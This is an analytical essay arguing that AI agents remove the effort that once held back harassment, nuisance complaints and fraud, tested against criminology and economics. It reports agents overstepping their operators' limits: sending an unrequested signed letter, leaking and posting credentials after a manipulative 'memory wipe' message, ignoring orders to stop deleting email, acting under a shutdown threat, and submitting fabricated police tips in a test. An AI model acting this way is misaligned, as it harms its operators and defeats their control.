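# How AI agents extend the agency of their operators, and why scarce agency has kept antisocial behaviour in check

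## The argument that social order depends on scarce agency

AI agents are programs in which a language model repeatedly observes a situation, decides on a next step and carries it out through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Many antisocial acts, from harassing a stranger to flooding a public office with complaints, take time, skill and persistence, and most people who feel tempted never get round to them. One worry is that people behave well partly because behaving badly is tedious, and that agents may lead more of them to behave badly by removing the tedium. "Scarce agency" refers to the condition in which each person can carry out only a few of the things they might wish to do.

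A harmless case shows how AI agents can make agency less scarce. In May 2026 the mathematician Hannah Fry released a video about an agent that she had built with the software engineer Brendan Maginnis. The agent chose the name Cassandra, and for about two weeks they let it use a bank card, an email address and social media accounts. As Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) recounts, they told Cassandra to report a pothole in the London borough of Greenwich. It found the right address and filed a complaint. It also sent a letter to her member of parliament (MP), which nobody had asked for, and put her real name at the bottom. According to *A Postscript about Claude Mythos*, a blog post that summarises the video, this took seconds. Denhard and Wagstaffe say in *Dr Hannah Fry's AI Agent Experiment*, a podcast episode about the video, that Fry had not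 explicitly permitted the signature.

Reporting a pothole is not antisocial, but it takes effort without an AI agent. A resident has to look up the complaints address, find out who the local MP is, think of something to say and decide that the problem is worth an evening. Most people give up before finishing, and an MP's office presumably has only enough staff to handle letters from the people who finish.

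### How an agent works

Fry and Maginnis built Cass with OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented one, and connects a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Google to the user's files and services. In its core cycle, as the *Postscript* describes it, the program takes a screenshot or reads some text, sends this to the model and requests the next step. It then performs that step, which might be a keystroke, a click or an email, and checks the result. The cycle repeats dozens of times a minute until the task is finished.

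A chatbot also uses a language model, but a person has to read each answer and act on it. The loop does both without a person, and with three additions it can pursue a goal for days.

Scheduling lets the loop start without a new command. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site on computer crime, describes OpenClaw as designed to take the initiative based on what it knows about its user's life. Several commercial agents do the same from rented machines. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each of OpenAI's "Dots" is always on and has its own cloud computer, so it can keep working while its user sleeps.

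A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the program keeps notes in files and feeds them back to the model. *Agents Unleashed*, an explainer on OpenClaw, reports that agents sometimes posted manifestos, life stories and spam on a public site with no prompt beyond the descriptions users had written in the agents' default memory files. Cass re-sent its whole history to the model at every decision, which makes the total text sent grow much faster than the task. If each step adds one unit of text, a job of 100 steps sends 1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to 100, or 5,050 units in all.

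Accounts let an agent contact people in someone else's name. An email from Cass, for example, arrived as an email from Fry. Agents can also acquire new accounts while they work. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes how an OpenClaw agent belonging to Alex Finn, an app creator, obtained a phone number online one night in January 2026, connected itself to a voice system and rang him during the day until he picked up, to ask for its next assignment. Calling someone that persistently would have been harassment if they had not wanted to hear from Finn.

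The operator of an agent is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it goals and accounts, and can stop it. Cass's operators were Fry and Maginnis, not the companies whose models it consulted. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) follows the economist Amartya Sen in treating human agency as the capacity of individuals to pursue goals they value. The argument about scarcity needs a plainer definition that doesn't imply approval of the goal. Here, agency means the practical capacity to carry out an intention, which is made up of time, attention, skill and persistence. Both a stalker and a diligent parish councillor have agency in this sense, and an AI agent adds to the agency of its operator.

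### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some people would do a given harmful or burdensome act if it were easy.
2. The effort it takes stops many of them.
3. Institutions rely on that effort to keep the number of such acts manageable, usually without anyone having planned it so.
4. AI agents remove much of the effort for whoever operates them.
5. So the number of such acts will grow, unless some other restraint takes the place of effort.

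Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The second is harder to establish, because a person who refrains out of conscience and a person who refrains out of laziness look the same from outside. Besides effort, people are held back by the guilt, shame or discomfort they would feel at doing wrong, and by the expected sanction, which is the chance of being identified and punished multiplied by the severity of the punishment. If conscience is nearly all that prevents some act, making the act easier will change little. But if many people are close to doing it and only the effort stops them, a small drop in effort could lead to a great many more such acts. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many people are in that position, which nobody can infer from how rare the act is today.

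Fry's experiment gives mixed support to the fourth premise. The complaint and the letter cost her almost nothing. But when asked to buy 50 paperclips, Cass found a bargain, could not get past the website's checks against automated visitors, and ran up more than $100 in model charges. Denhard and Wagstaffe put the potential saving at 50 pence. Cass also designed a novelty mug and opened an online shop without instructions on how to do either. When the team threatened to switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m., it sent out a stream of messages and social posts, wrote to a newspaper's technology editor and pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London, but sold none. This was one agent, run by a professional engineer for a video, so it shows what can happen but very little about how often. Still, it suggests that an agent that is good at sending messages but poor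 at getting results from them could serve an operator who only wants to pester somebody, even though it would fail one who wants a sale.

The argument predicts more antisocial behaviour only if no other restraint replaces effort. Much of the disagreement is about whether other restraints might develop by themselves or institutions might have to build them. Effort also stops people from doing things that others would welcome. The tedium that keeps a crank from sending another letter can also keep a resident from reporting a pothole. Any assessment of what is lost when agency becomes plentiful therefore has to weigh the new complaints that deserve a hearing against those that do not.

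### Institutions built on scarce attention

The fullest statement of the third premise appears in Nicklas Berild Lundblad's *The token race*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Unpredictable Patterns. He was responding to news that local councils in England were adopting AI for planning applications, in part because residents had begun to send in objections written by AI. He foresaw a race between automated requests and automated replies.

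Lundblad starts from a 1969 talk in which Herbert Simon observed that information consumes the attention of its recipients, so a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention. Search engines and social networks made money by rationing people's existing attention. Lundblad argues that AI produces more attention, in a form that can substitute for a person's own. He then asks what attention consumes, and answers that it consumes institutions. Most institutions presuppose that neither the citizen nor the state can attend to everything, a condition nobody had to write down because it had always been true.

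The simplest of his examples is a queue for concert tickets that go on sale at an announced hour. The queue works because not everyone will give up the time to wait. If each fan can send any number of agents to wait instead, it becomes a lottery, with tickets going to whichever programs happen to arrive first. A commentary from McMaster University adds that a person holding 200 places in a street for a reseller would attract attention at once, whereas a single buyer online can appear as hundreds of separate people. The online queue therefore lacks the sanction of angry neighbours.

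Lundblad argues that peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, depends on a serious paper being harder to write than to evaluate. Once submitting a paper takes almost no effort but reviewing it still takes a human expert hours, manuscripts pile up. Reviewers can then give up, have machines do their reading, or reject papers on superficial signs that have less and less to do with the content. He says this is already starting to happen, with journals overwhelmed and reviewers quietly running submissions through their own models, but he gives no figures.

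His third example is the law, where the state would be the one with abundant agency. No state has ever been able to enforce every rule against every person. With surveillance and AI it might come close, and Lundblad thinks the law would lose legitimacy as a result. People put up with rules partly because they sometimes get away with breaking them. He writes that an institution is unbearable without some gaps in enforcement, though too many make it meaningless.

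These examples support the third premise better than they support the argument as a whole. None of them requires a malicious person. The fan who sends ten agents to a queue and the academic who submits twice as many papers would trouble no one if they were alone in doing so. Such acts, which are minor or even lawful individually but a burden in large numbers, are nuisances. Conscience hardly restrains them because no single act feels wrong. The example of the law, which does not concern private misconduct, shows that scarcity has protected people from institutions as well as institutions from people. This is a reason to doubt that the loss would fall on only one side.

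Lundblad also qualifies the word "infinite", which he uses for much of the essay. Machine attention costs money, because providers charge for it by the token, a small unit of text. In a contest of attention, the party that can afford the most tokens wins, an advantage he calls attentive power. Attention would then still be scarce, but limited by money instead of time. It is not obvious whether that is less fair. Everyone has the same number of hours in a day, but Lundblad concedes that requiring people to object to a planning application in person would admit only those with time to spare.

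Lundblad writes about attention throughout his essay. Fry's video presents the same idea as a point about scarce agency, and the speaker is very probably Lundblad. The *Postscript* credits the idea to a philosopher it calls "Nicholas Lmblad", and its examples (ticket queues, law enforcement, markets) are those of the essay. The speaker imagines people whose agents can will a thousand times more than a human being can. Attention is one ingredient of agency, and for some acts it is nearly the only one that matters. Waiting in a queue takes no skill, and objecting to a neighbour's extension takes little. But breaking into a company's network or running a convincing blackmail also takes know-how and steady follow-through, so an account based on attention alone would miss much of what an agent supplies. The term "attention" does, however, also fit the receiving end, because attention is what runs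 short at the council or the journal, and agents can exhaust it without making any individual sender more skilled.

12 Grams of Carbon's *OpenClaw is dangerous* (February 2026) gives the plainest statement of the argument as it applies to deliberate harm. It argues that most people are good most of the time, but that some "would blackmail all the time if it was simply easier to do", and refrain because blackmail is hard and they would probably be caught. An agent need not weaken both restraints. It clearly reduces the work of searching a stranger's public traces for something compromising, but it may not make the blackmailer harder to catch. The essay argues that it does, describing these systems as nearly anonymous and noting that OpenClaw runs on the user's own hardware, so a victim has no company to report the user to. But a blackmailer still has to collect the money, and the essay is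 best read as a hypothesis because it gives no evidence of how many people are held back only by the difficulty and risk of blackmail.

### Intent, carelessness and misbehaviour that nobody asked for

The same essay divides the risks into bad people doing bad things and bad AI doing bad things. This leaves out operators who mean no harm but pay no attention to what their agents do. Such operators may turn out to be common.

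The argument from scarcity applies directly when the operator intends the harm. Krebs on Security reports a case that Amazon's cloud business described in February 2026. A Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical skill used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. The attacker relied mainly on one service to develop tools and plan attacks, and used another for help moving around inside a network. When a system was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one. Amazon's CJ Moses concluded that the advantage lay in efficiency and scale, not deeper skill. The AI had supplied labour and enough competence to use well-known methods, which is roughly what the fourth premise predicts.

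A careless operator gives an agent a broad goal and wide access, then stops checking on it. The person behind the agent that published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, described supervising it with replies of five to ten words. Careless people used to be limited to the damage they could do personally, and they usually stopped when they got bored. An agent carries on after its operator has lost interest. Scarce agency therefore restrained negligence too, though writers on the subject seldom say so.

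Agents sometimes do things their operators did not want or had expressly forbidden. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her email in bulk and ignored her orders to stop, so she had to run to the computer to halt it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) reports that during an internal test at Anthropic, the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent police fabricated information about an unsolved murder. The first two premises do not apply to such cases, because nobody with bad intentions was waiting for the act to become easy. Preventing them depends more on how companies build and test models than on deterring users.

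These cases overlap in practice. Cass's letter to the MP went beyond its instructions, but Fry and Maginnis had given it an email account to see what it would do. Outsiders can also take over an agent. Fry's team told Cass not to share anything sensitive with George, a new member of their chat group who was actually Fry on another phone number. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass handed over usernames, passwords and access keys, and then posted them on a public web page. Maginnis blamed the combination of private data, internet access and exposure to instructions from untrusted people. Anyone who sends the right message to such an agent can use its operator's access without setting up anything themselves, and the results will carry the operator's name.

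### How many people can now be operators

When OpenClaw appeared, people had to be somewhat comfortable with software to run an agent, and Krebs on Security wrote in March 2026 that OpenClaw was popular with developers and IT workers. By the autumn, large companies were selling or giving away agents that people could use without that comfort with software. Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026 and describes it in *Introducing Muse* (2026) as an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Muse books, buys and negotiates for its user from a virtual machine dedicated to that person. Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both Muse and OpenAI's rival product can access a user's emails, logins and calendar.

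CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half. On active use, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* described internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when somewhat more than 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. The other services were smaller. SpaceXAI's Grok Bot had 418,000 weekly users in mid-September, up 24% in a week, and the start-up Instinct had more than 100,000, according to Dong Jing (董静) in *个人Agent入口大战升级*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

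OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers who paid $100 a month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December the company opened it to subscribers who pay $20, and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. She doesn't say how many people use it. She explains that the price could fall because OpenAI now sends many tasks to cheaper models. OpenAI says that one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. An agent's persistence therefore seems likely to cost less than Fry's $100 hunt for paperclips suggests.

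Counting people also understates the number of agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, claimed 1.5 million registered agents. An investigation cited in LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) found 17,000 human owners in Moltbook's database, or about 88 agents per owner. One person could easily have registered millions of agents, and humans posing as agents wrote some of the posts, so the average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical user had.

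## Theories of how effort restrains harmful behaviour

Several million people now have an AI agent that could do tedious work for them. How many will use it to harass somebody or swamp a public office depends on what has stopped them so far. Economists, criminologists, lawyers and security researchers wrote about this before AI agents existed, and they mostly agree that effort restrains people. They disagree about how much it matters compared with conscience and punishment, and about whether the effects of removing it would appear gradually or all at once.

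### The decision to act

The standard economic account of offending comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than he could get by using his time and other resources elsewhere. Criminals have much the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. The number of offences a person commits then depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all variable that includes the income available from honest work and the person's willingness to break the law.

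Effort has no term of its own in Becker's formula. It is implicit in the time and resources that the offender could have used elsewhere. A simplified version of the model can bring it into the open. A person acts when

b > e + m + p × s

Here b is the benefit of the act to that person, e is the effort cost, m is the moral cost, and p × s is the expected sanction, where p is the chance of punishment and s is its severity. All amounts are in euros, including satisfaction, since Becker counted "psychic" income from an offence along with money. The simplification leaves out his treatment of risk, which allows for people who fear a small chance of a heavy penalty more or less than they would if they considered only p × s.

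When the effort an act requires (e) falls, people for whom it was not quite worth the trouble start doing it, and people who were already doing it can do it more often.

The following numbers are invented. In a city of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 hold a grudge against a neighbour, a company or an official. Sending a nasty, well-researched letter would be worth between 0 and 50 euros to each of them, with values spread evenly across that range. Writing the letter takes an evening of effort, equivalent to losing 45 euros. An agent reduces that to 1 euro. Moral reluctance and the expected sanction are together equivalent to losing 4 euros in a lenient version of the city and 30 euros in a strict one.

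| Effort cost (euros) | People who act in the lenient city (other costs 4) | People who act in the strict city (other costs 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 400 | 0 |
| 20 | 10,400 | 0 |
| 10 | 14,400 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 18,000 | 7,600 |

In the lenient city, the total cost falls from 49 euros to 5, and the number of senders rises from 400 to 18,000. In the strict city, the total falls from 75 euros to 31, and the number rises from 0 to 7,600. Each euro off the total adds 400 senders, but only once the total is below 50 euros, the most anybody would gain. The first 25 euros of savings in the strict city therefore add nobody, and the next 19 add all 7,600. Seeing no letters there while effort falls from 45 euros to 20 doesn't show that effort has no effect.

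So the effect of reducing the effort required depends on the restraints that remain. If the other costs had come to 49 euros or more, nobody would have acted, even with an agent.

Repetition widens the gap between the two cities. Suppose each further letter costs the same as the one before but gives its sender half as much satisfaction. Before agents, the 400 senders in the lenient city stop after one letter. With agents, a second letter is worthwhile for anyone whose grudge is worth more than 10 euros, a third for anyone above 20 and a fourth for anyone above 40. The city gets 50,000 letters, 125 times as many as before, from 45 times as many people. In the strict city nobody sends a second letter, because it would cost 31 euros and be worth only 25 to even the angriest person.

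The other restraints may weaken too. Becker approximated the output of police and courts by the number of offences they clear by conviction, which is p multiplied by the number of offences. If the police in the lenient city can clear 40 cases a year, the chance of punishment is 10% when there are 400 letters and less than 0.1% when there are 50,000. Keeping it at 10% would require clearing 5,000 cases, which would cost more. Reducing the effort an offence takes can therefore lower the expected sanction, even if the law stays the same and agents do nothing to hide their operators.

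The example's most artificial assumption is that the grudges are spread evenly in value. If most were worth 2 or 3 euros, the lenient city would get few new letters. If they clustered around 40 euros, nearly all the new letters would arrive as the effort cost fell past 36 euros. Estimating the real distribution requires cases in which effort actually changed.

### Opportunities and guardians

In 1979, the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson reached a similar view with less interest in the offender's reasoning. Their paper, *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*, introduced routine activity theory, which holds that most predatory crimes require a likely offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian around. A neighbour at a window can often serve as the guardian. Crime can therefore rise even if no more people are inclined to commit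 it. For instance, when more people spend the day away from home, burglars have more empty houses to target.

In this theory, effort is the difficulty of bringing offender and target together. An agent with an email account removes most of that difficulty for any act that consists of sending messages. The offender does not have to be present or even awake, and can reach any target who has a public email address.

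The effect on guardians is less certain. A person holding 200 places in a street queue has neighbours who can object, while an agent has none. But a spam filter is also a guardian, as is an agent that reads its owner's mail first. On this theory, abuse should grow most where agents can reach targets without such protection, such as a small council's inbox or a volunteer's project page, and need not grow at all where both sides have agents.

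From around 1980, Ronald Clarke, a British criminologist who worked at the Home Office, applied the same way of thinking to crime prevention. His approach, situational crime prevention, changes the settings in which people offend and sets aside why they become offenders. He and Derek Cornish later grouped its techniques under five aims: increase the effort, increase the risks, reduce the rewards, reduce provocations and remove excuses. These fit the model quite well. More effort raises e, more risk raises p, and removing excuses raises m. Smaller rewards and fewer provocations both lower b, since a person who hasn't been insulted has less to gain from revenge.

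Clarke treats friction as something to add deliberately. AI agents would weaken some kinds of friction more than others. A bollard or a steering lock works as well against a thief who has an agent as against one who doesn't, but an agent can fill in a long form, or cite the relevant policy in an objection, with almost no effort. An office that relied on long forms to keep complaints down would have to use measures that serve Clarke's other four aims, and some of these, such as identifying who sent each complaint, are much more intrusive than a form.

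Critics of situational prevention have long objected that thwarted offenders go elsewhere. Its defenders reply that many don't, because going elsewhere also takes effort. AI agents weaken this defence by reducing that effort. The attacker in Amazon's report could be selective, abandoning well-defended systems for easier ones, because AI was doing much of the work.

### Why most people never meet a targeted attacker

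Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet and many of them neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in any year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley attributed this to the cost of giving victims individual attention. Bulk spam and other scalable attacks cost little more for two million people than for one million, while an attack that needs work on each victim costs twice as much when the number of victims doubles.

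Herley compared mass and personalised attacks using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour on each victim, at the American minimum wage, could reach 386 people. Personal attention makes an attack more likely to succeed. In a study of phishing, where a fraudulent message tricks people into revealing passwords, generic emails fooled 16% of recipients and targeted ones fooled 72%. But this 4.5-fold gain is far smaller than the spam campaign's advantage in reach, which is nearly a million to one.

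A targeted attacker therefore has to be able to identify people who are worth far more than average. This leaves out almost everybody, because wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. The rest escaped because they were not worth an hour of a criminal's time. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer's dog. Knowing the dog's name may occasionally open an account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

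Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calculates how well an attacker must be able to tell profitable victims from everyone else. Suppose one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker must succeed once in every 20 attempts to cover the costs. The attacker looks for visible signs of a good victim, such as an occupation or a postcode. By Bayes' theorem, when good victims are rare, the chance that somebody with those signs is a good victim is roughly the base rate multiplied by how much more common the signs are among good victims than among everyone else. To raise that chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, the signs must be 500 times more common among good victims. Herley shows how demanding this is by comparing it with mammography, where, after decades of refinement, a positive result is only about 14.5 times more common among women who have breast cancer than among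 those who don't.

Herley says cost is the main thing that restrains attackers, and the same formula suggests what would happen if cost fell. If an agent made each attempt 45 times cheaper, as in the invented city, one success in 900 attempts would be enough, and the signs would need to be only about 11 times more common among good victims than among other people. A method of picking victims that was no more accurate than mammography would be good enough. The agent could also collect the signs, including dogs' names, by reading what people post. At the extreme, targeted abuse would cost so little per victim that it would follow the rule for spam, which Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes from a talk by Herley: "you attack everyone as often as possible."

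Herley's work also gives reasons to doubt that fraud would grow that fast. Getting into an account is much easier than getting money out of it. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves need "mules", people who receive the stolen money and pass it on by an irreversible method. Each mule can be used only once or twice, and an agent that steals more passwords doesn't produce more mules. Mass attacks are also easy to notice, so they alert defenders and attract other thieves, whose competition lowers the value of what they steal.

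Personalising bulk mail is also not always profitable. In the spam campaign, a 4.5-fold gain would have justified spending only about $0.00002 more on each message. For a 200-token message, the sender would need a model priced below 10 cents per million tokens, and any research on the recipient would add to the cost. Frauds that earn more from the average victim could justify a higher price.

These limits apply to crime for money, which is all that Herley set out to explain. Someone who wants to torment a former partner already knows the target and doesn't need a profit. Herley mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours breaking into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. Herley doubts that they could have made any money from this, and they apparently didn't need to. Effort was therefore probably a larger part of what held back spiteful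 people than of what held back fraudsters. If so, cheap agents should increase targeted abuse out of spite more than they increase fraud.

### Costs that protect people by accident

Another part of the argument from scarce agency is that institutions rely on effort to limit harmful conduct without having planned to. The closest match in legal scholarship is Surden's (2007) essay *Structural Rights in Privacy*. It builds on the law professor Lawrence Lessig's observation that markets, social norms and the physical or technical state of the world regulate conduct alongside law. People build some physical barriers, such as fences, to keep others out. Surden was more interested in barriers that nobody put up, which he called latent structural constraints. These are practical difficulties that arise from the technology of the day and happen to make some conduct too laborious to be common.

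His main example is the paper court file. American court records are public and can contain social security numbers and financial details. Before courts kept them electronically, a snoop had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for large files and read through thousands of pages. Anybody could do this to one person, but not routinely to thousands. Searchable documents on public websites removed that protection without a vote by any legislature.

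Surden compares such a loss to the repeal of a privacy law, after which everyone would know they had lost a right. When a practical barrier disappears, people may not realise that it was protecting them. There may be no law simply because none had seemed necessary, but its absence can look like a decision to leave the matter unregulated. He suggests that legislators treat a replacement law as the continuation of an old protection, which is easier to win support for than a new right.

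He also expects these losses to be sudden. A law only deters, because people can break it and some do, whereas a high enough effort requirement stops nearly everyone until it disappears. This is hard to reconcile with Becker's picture, in which people respond by degrees to changes in incentives, but the strict city partly resolves the conflict. Nothing happens there as the cost of effort falls from 45 euros to 20, but by the time it reaches 1 euro there are 7,600 letters. If a technology causes that whole fall within a year or two, the change will look abrupt to the people opening the letters.

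Surden advises asking which tasks a new technology makes easier, and then what conduct their difficulty was preventing. He applied this to radio tags, which shops were starting to attach to goods, and concluded that people could lose the privacy of a closed briefcase because a tag reader can identify tagged items through its sides. For AI agents, the list of easier tasks would begin with finding an address, writing a message, following it up and persisting for weeks. A home address that was public but took an afternoon to find would no longer be private in practice.

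Surden acknowledges that effort is a crude restraint. The effort of using a records office, for example, presumably deterred local historians as well as snoops. He sees an opportunity to replace lost restraints with laws that target only the harmful conduct. A ban on using agents to contact people who have asked to be left alone would not affect a resident reporting a pothole. But someone has to enforce a ban, whereas a council needed no enforcement budget when it could rely on effort to restrain people.

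### Whether conscience and punishment matter more

All of this may overrate effort, if norms and fear of punishment do most of the restraining.

*Liars and Outliers* (2012), by the American security technologist Bruce Schneier, is the best-known book on restraints of this sort. It opens with a stranger who came to unclog a drain. Schneier let him in without checking who he was, the man accepted a cheque without examining it, and neither robbed the other. Schneier uses "cooperating" for acting in the interest of the group and "defecting" for acting against it in one's own interest. Every complex society has some defectors, and it can function as long as there are not too many. When there are too many, even honest people stop trusting one another.

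Schneier's *Liars and Outliers* describes four pressures that keep defection low: moral, reputational and institutional pressure, and security systems. The *Review of Liars and Outliers* on Schneier's website explains that morals and reputation were enough in small societies where everyone knew everyone else, but larger societies also needed institutions such as the police. In *Inkwell*, an online discussion of the book, Schneier calls all four a form of coercion. The list covers effort that someone builds into a security system, such as a lock, but not tedium that nobody designed. The argument from scarce agency therefore implies that the list is incomplete.

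Schneier's framework nonetheless gives a reason to worry about harm taking less effort, even if the number of ill-disposed people never grows. According to the book's question-and-answer page on Shepherd, a website for readers, technology increases the "scope of defection", the amount of damage that defectors can do. Pressures that used to keep the total damage tolerable are then no longer enough. The lenient city could live with 400 people who each sent one nasty letter. With agents, one person could send all 400, even if conscience and reputation still restrained the other 999,999 residents.

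Becker's article gives the objection some empirical support. It cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich for seven serious crimes, based on data from American states. States where conviction was more likely had fewer offences, as did states with heavier punishment, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. The estimates could reflect other differences between states, and they did not measure effort. They also concern crimes such as robbery and burglary, which can realistically lead to prison.

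The objection is probably right for the gravest acts. Hardly anyone refrains from murder because of the effort involved, and when m is far greater than b, a fall in e changes nothing. The objection is weakest for nuisances such as flooding a planning office with complaints, where m and p × s are both close to zero and effort was almost the only deterrent. Harassment, false complaints and petty blackmail fall between these extremes, because people know these acts are wrong but can often expect the police to be too busy to investigate.

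Effort may also restrain harmful behaviour partly through conscience. If an act takes an evening, the person has time to calm down, or to mention the plan to a friend who talks them out of it. An agent that acts within seconds of an angry instruction removes that time. Delegating to a machine might also reduce the guilt people feel, which experiments could test.

Schneier points out that some people who defy a group's norms turn out to be right, such as those who helped escaped slaves reach Canada or hid Jews in wartime Europe. Effort must have held back people like them too, and a society that makes defection easier will get more of it from both conscientious and spiteful people.

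### Agency that money already buys

Companies and rich people have long been able to buy time, attention, skill and persistence by hiring lawyers, investigators, lobbyists and debt collectors. A firm with a grudge against a critic can pay others to pursue it, so its managers don't have to spend their own time. On this view, AI agents extend an existing power to people who could not previously afford it, and some of the alarm about agents may come from those who were used to having that power to themselves.

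This point has considerable merit. It implies that e, the effort required, was never an equal obstacle for everyone, since 45 euros' worth of effort is a serious obstacle to someone on a low wage but negligible to a corporation. It also implies that societies have some experience in restraining agency that is bought. Many countries restrict how often debt collectors may contact people, and courts can bar litigants who repeatedly bring hopeless cases.

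But hiring a person differs from running an agent because the fee has to compensate the person for their effort, moral discomfort and risk of punishment. An investigator who could lose a licence will charge more for dirty work or refuse it, and may later talk to a journalist or testify in court. A large harassment campaign needs many such people, any of whom could expose it. The price of an agent covers computing and the provider's margin. Whether the agent refuses depends on how a company trained the model, and the operator can try another model.

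Sharp and colleagues argue that earlier technologies mostly augmented what a person could do, whereas an agent is a delegate to which the user hands a whole goal. The user can hand over more goals, or run more agents, with little extra work. They describe inequality in this power along three dimensions: availability (whether someone has an agent at all), quality (the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability and access to tools) and quantity (how many agents someone can run at once).

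Sharp and colleagues think agents could spread power more evenly or concentrate it. Publicly provided agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now give up on the paperwork. Well-funded groups could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations or to produce propaganda tailored to each reader. When Sharp and colleagues wrote in October 2025, the first barrier was that few people had agents. Muse and its rivals have since lowered it. Better agents, and more of them, still cost more, because harder tasks use more computing and the best models are the most expensive. The researchers expect falling prices to make "good enough" agents widely accessible, even if gaps in quality and quantity persist.

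Many nuisances require only adequate work. Giving many people a power that only a few used to have can also have new effects on those who must deal with its use. For example, a planning office that could cope with three developers who had lawyers may not cope with 3,000 residents who have AI agents, even though no resident has more power than a developer had before.

*Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) lists ways an adversary can reduce another person's agency: blocking their actions, spoiling their planning, steering what they want, persuading them that their goals are out of reach, feeding them false information or leaving them with only bad options. Most of these require far more control and computing power than the victim has, which used to make them impractical against whole populations. Swarup argues that generative AI has changed this by making it trivial to produce customised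 messages in bulk. The paper is a research proposal and offers no data on how many people have used AI this way, but it does suggest that increasing one person's agency can reduce another's.

As agents get cheaper, companies will be able to buy more of them too. A firm that could afford ten lawyers can afford thousands of agents, so a household that gets its first agent in the same year may be no better matched against the firm than before. Sharp and colleagues cite studies of automated negotiation in which a sophisticated corporate agent consistently got better deals from a weaker consumer agent. How much agents narrow the gap between households and firms will depend on the contest. One agent may be enough to dispute a parking fine, but it is of little use in a contest that the side with more agents wins.

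## Evidence from before AI agents that effort holds people back

The example of the invented city doesn't show how many real people are close to acting. Finding out requires a case where an offence became easier or harder to commit while people's reasons for committing it probably stayed the same. A West German road-safety law and a new telephone service in New Jersey come close to this, because each made an offence harder or riskier. Email made unwanted advertising easier, because each message cost the sender almost nothing.

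### Motorcycle thieves and helmets

West Germany required riders of faster motorcycles to wear a helmet from January 1976, and extended the rule to slower ones in July 1978. There was no penalty for ignoring it until on-the-spot fines began in August 1980. After that, a rider without a helmet attracted attention, so anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse needed to have a helmet with him already.

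*Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) used police records from 1972 to 1986 to calculate thefts per registered motorcycle. The theft rate did not respond to the helmet rule while there was no fine for breaking it. The rate began to fall once fines were introduced, and by 1986 it was less than 40% of its 1980 level. *Step 49* of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide for crime analysts reports that thefts fell from roughly 150,000 a year to 50,000.

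A helmet costs little, and a professional thief could add one to his tools. The researchers therefore think the law mainly stopped joyriders and people who wanted to get home after the last bus. They had no records of why thieves took the motorcycles, and inferred this partly from how much theft fell. If they are right, most motorcycle thefts had been committed on impulse, and having to plan ahead was enough to prevent them. In the model, this would mean that many thieves had only slightly more to gain than to lose.

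The fines applied to the whole country, so the researchers had no region without them for comparison and had to rule out other explanations for the fall in motorcycle theft. A decline in the number of teenagers should have reduced other kinds of theft too, but all other theft rose by 21% between 1980 and 1986. Young men had not started buying motorcycles instead of stealing them, since registrations did not rise after 1980. The evidence against better locks as the cause is weaker, since it rests on car owners not seeming to have become more careful.

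Similar falls in other countries are stronger evidence. London recorded 5,280 motorcycle thefts in the year before Britain's helmet law took effect in June 1973 and 3,997 in the year after, a drop of 24%. In the Netherlands, where a helmet law took effect in February 1975, the share of respondents to a national survey who reported a motorcycle theft fell from 10.0% to 6.4% within a year. It is unlikely that three laws in three different years each coincided with an unrelated fall in motorcycle theft.

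The German decline took six years. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the slow pace to gradually stricter enforcement and to word getting around. People have to learn that an act has become easier or harder before they change what they do, so the loss of a practical barrier may not have the sudden effects Surden expected. The same delay presumably applies to agents.

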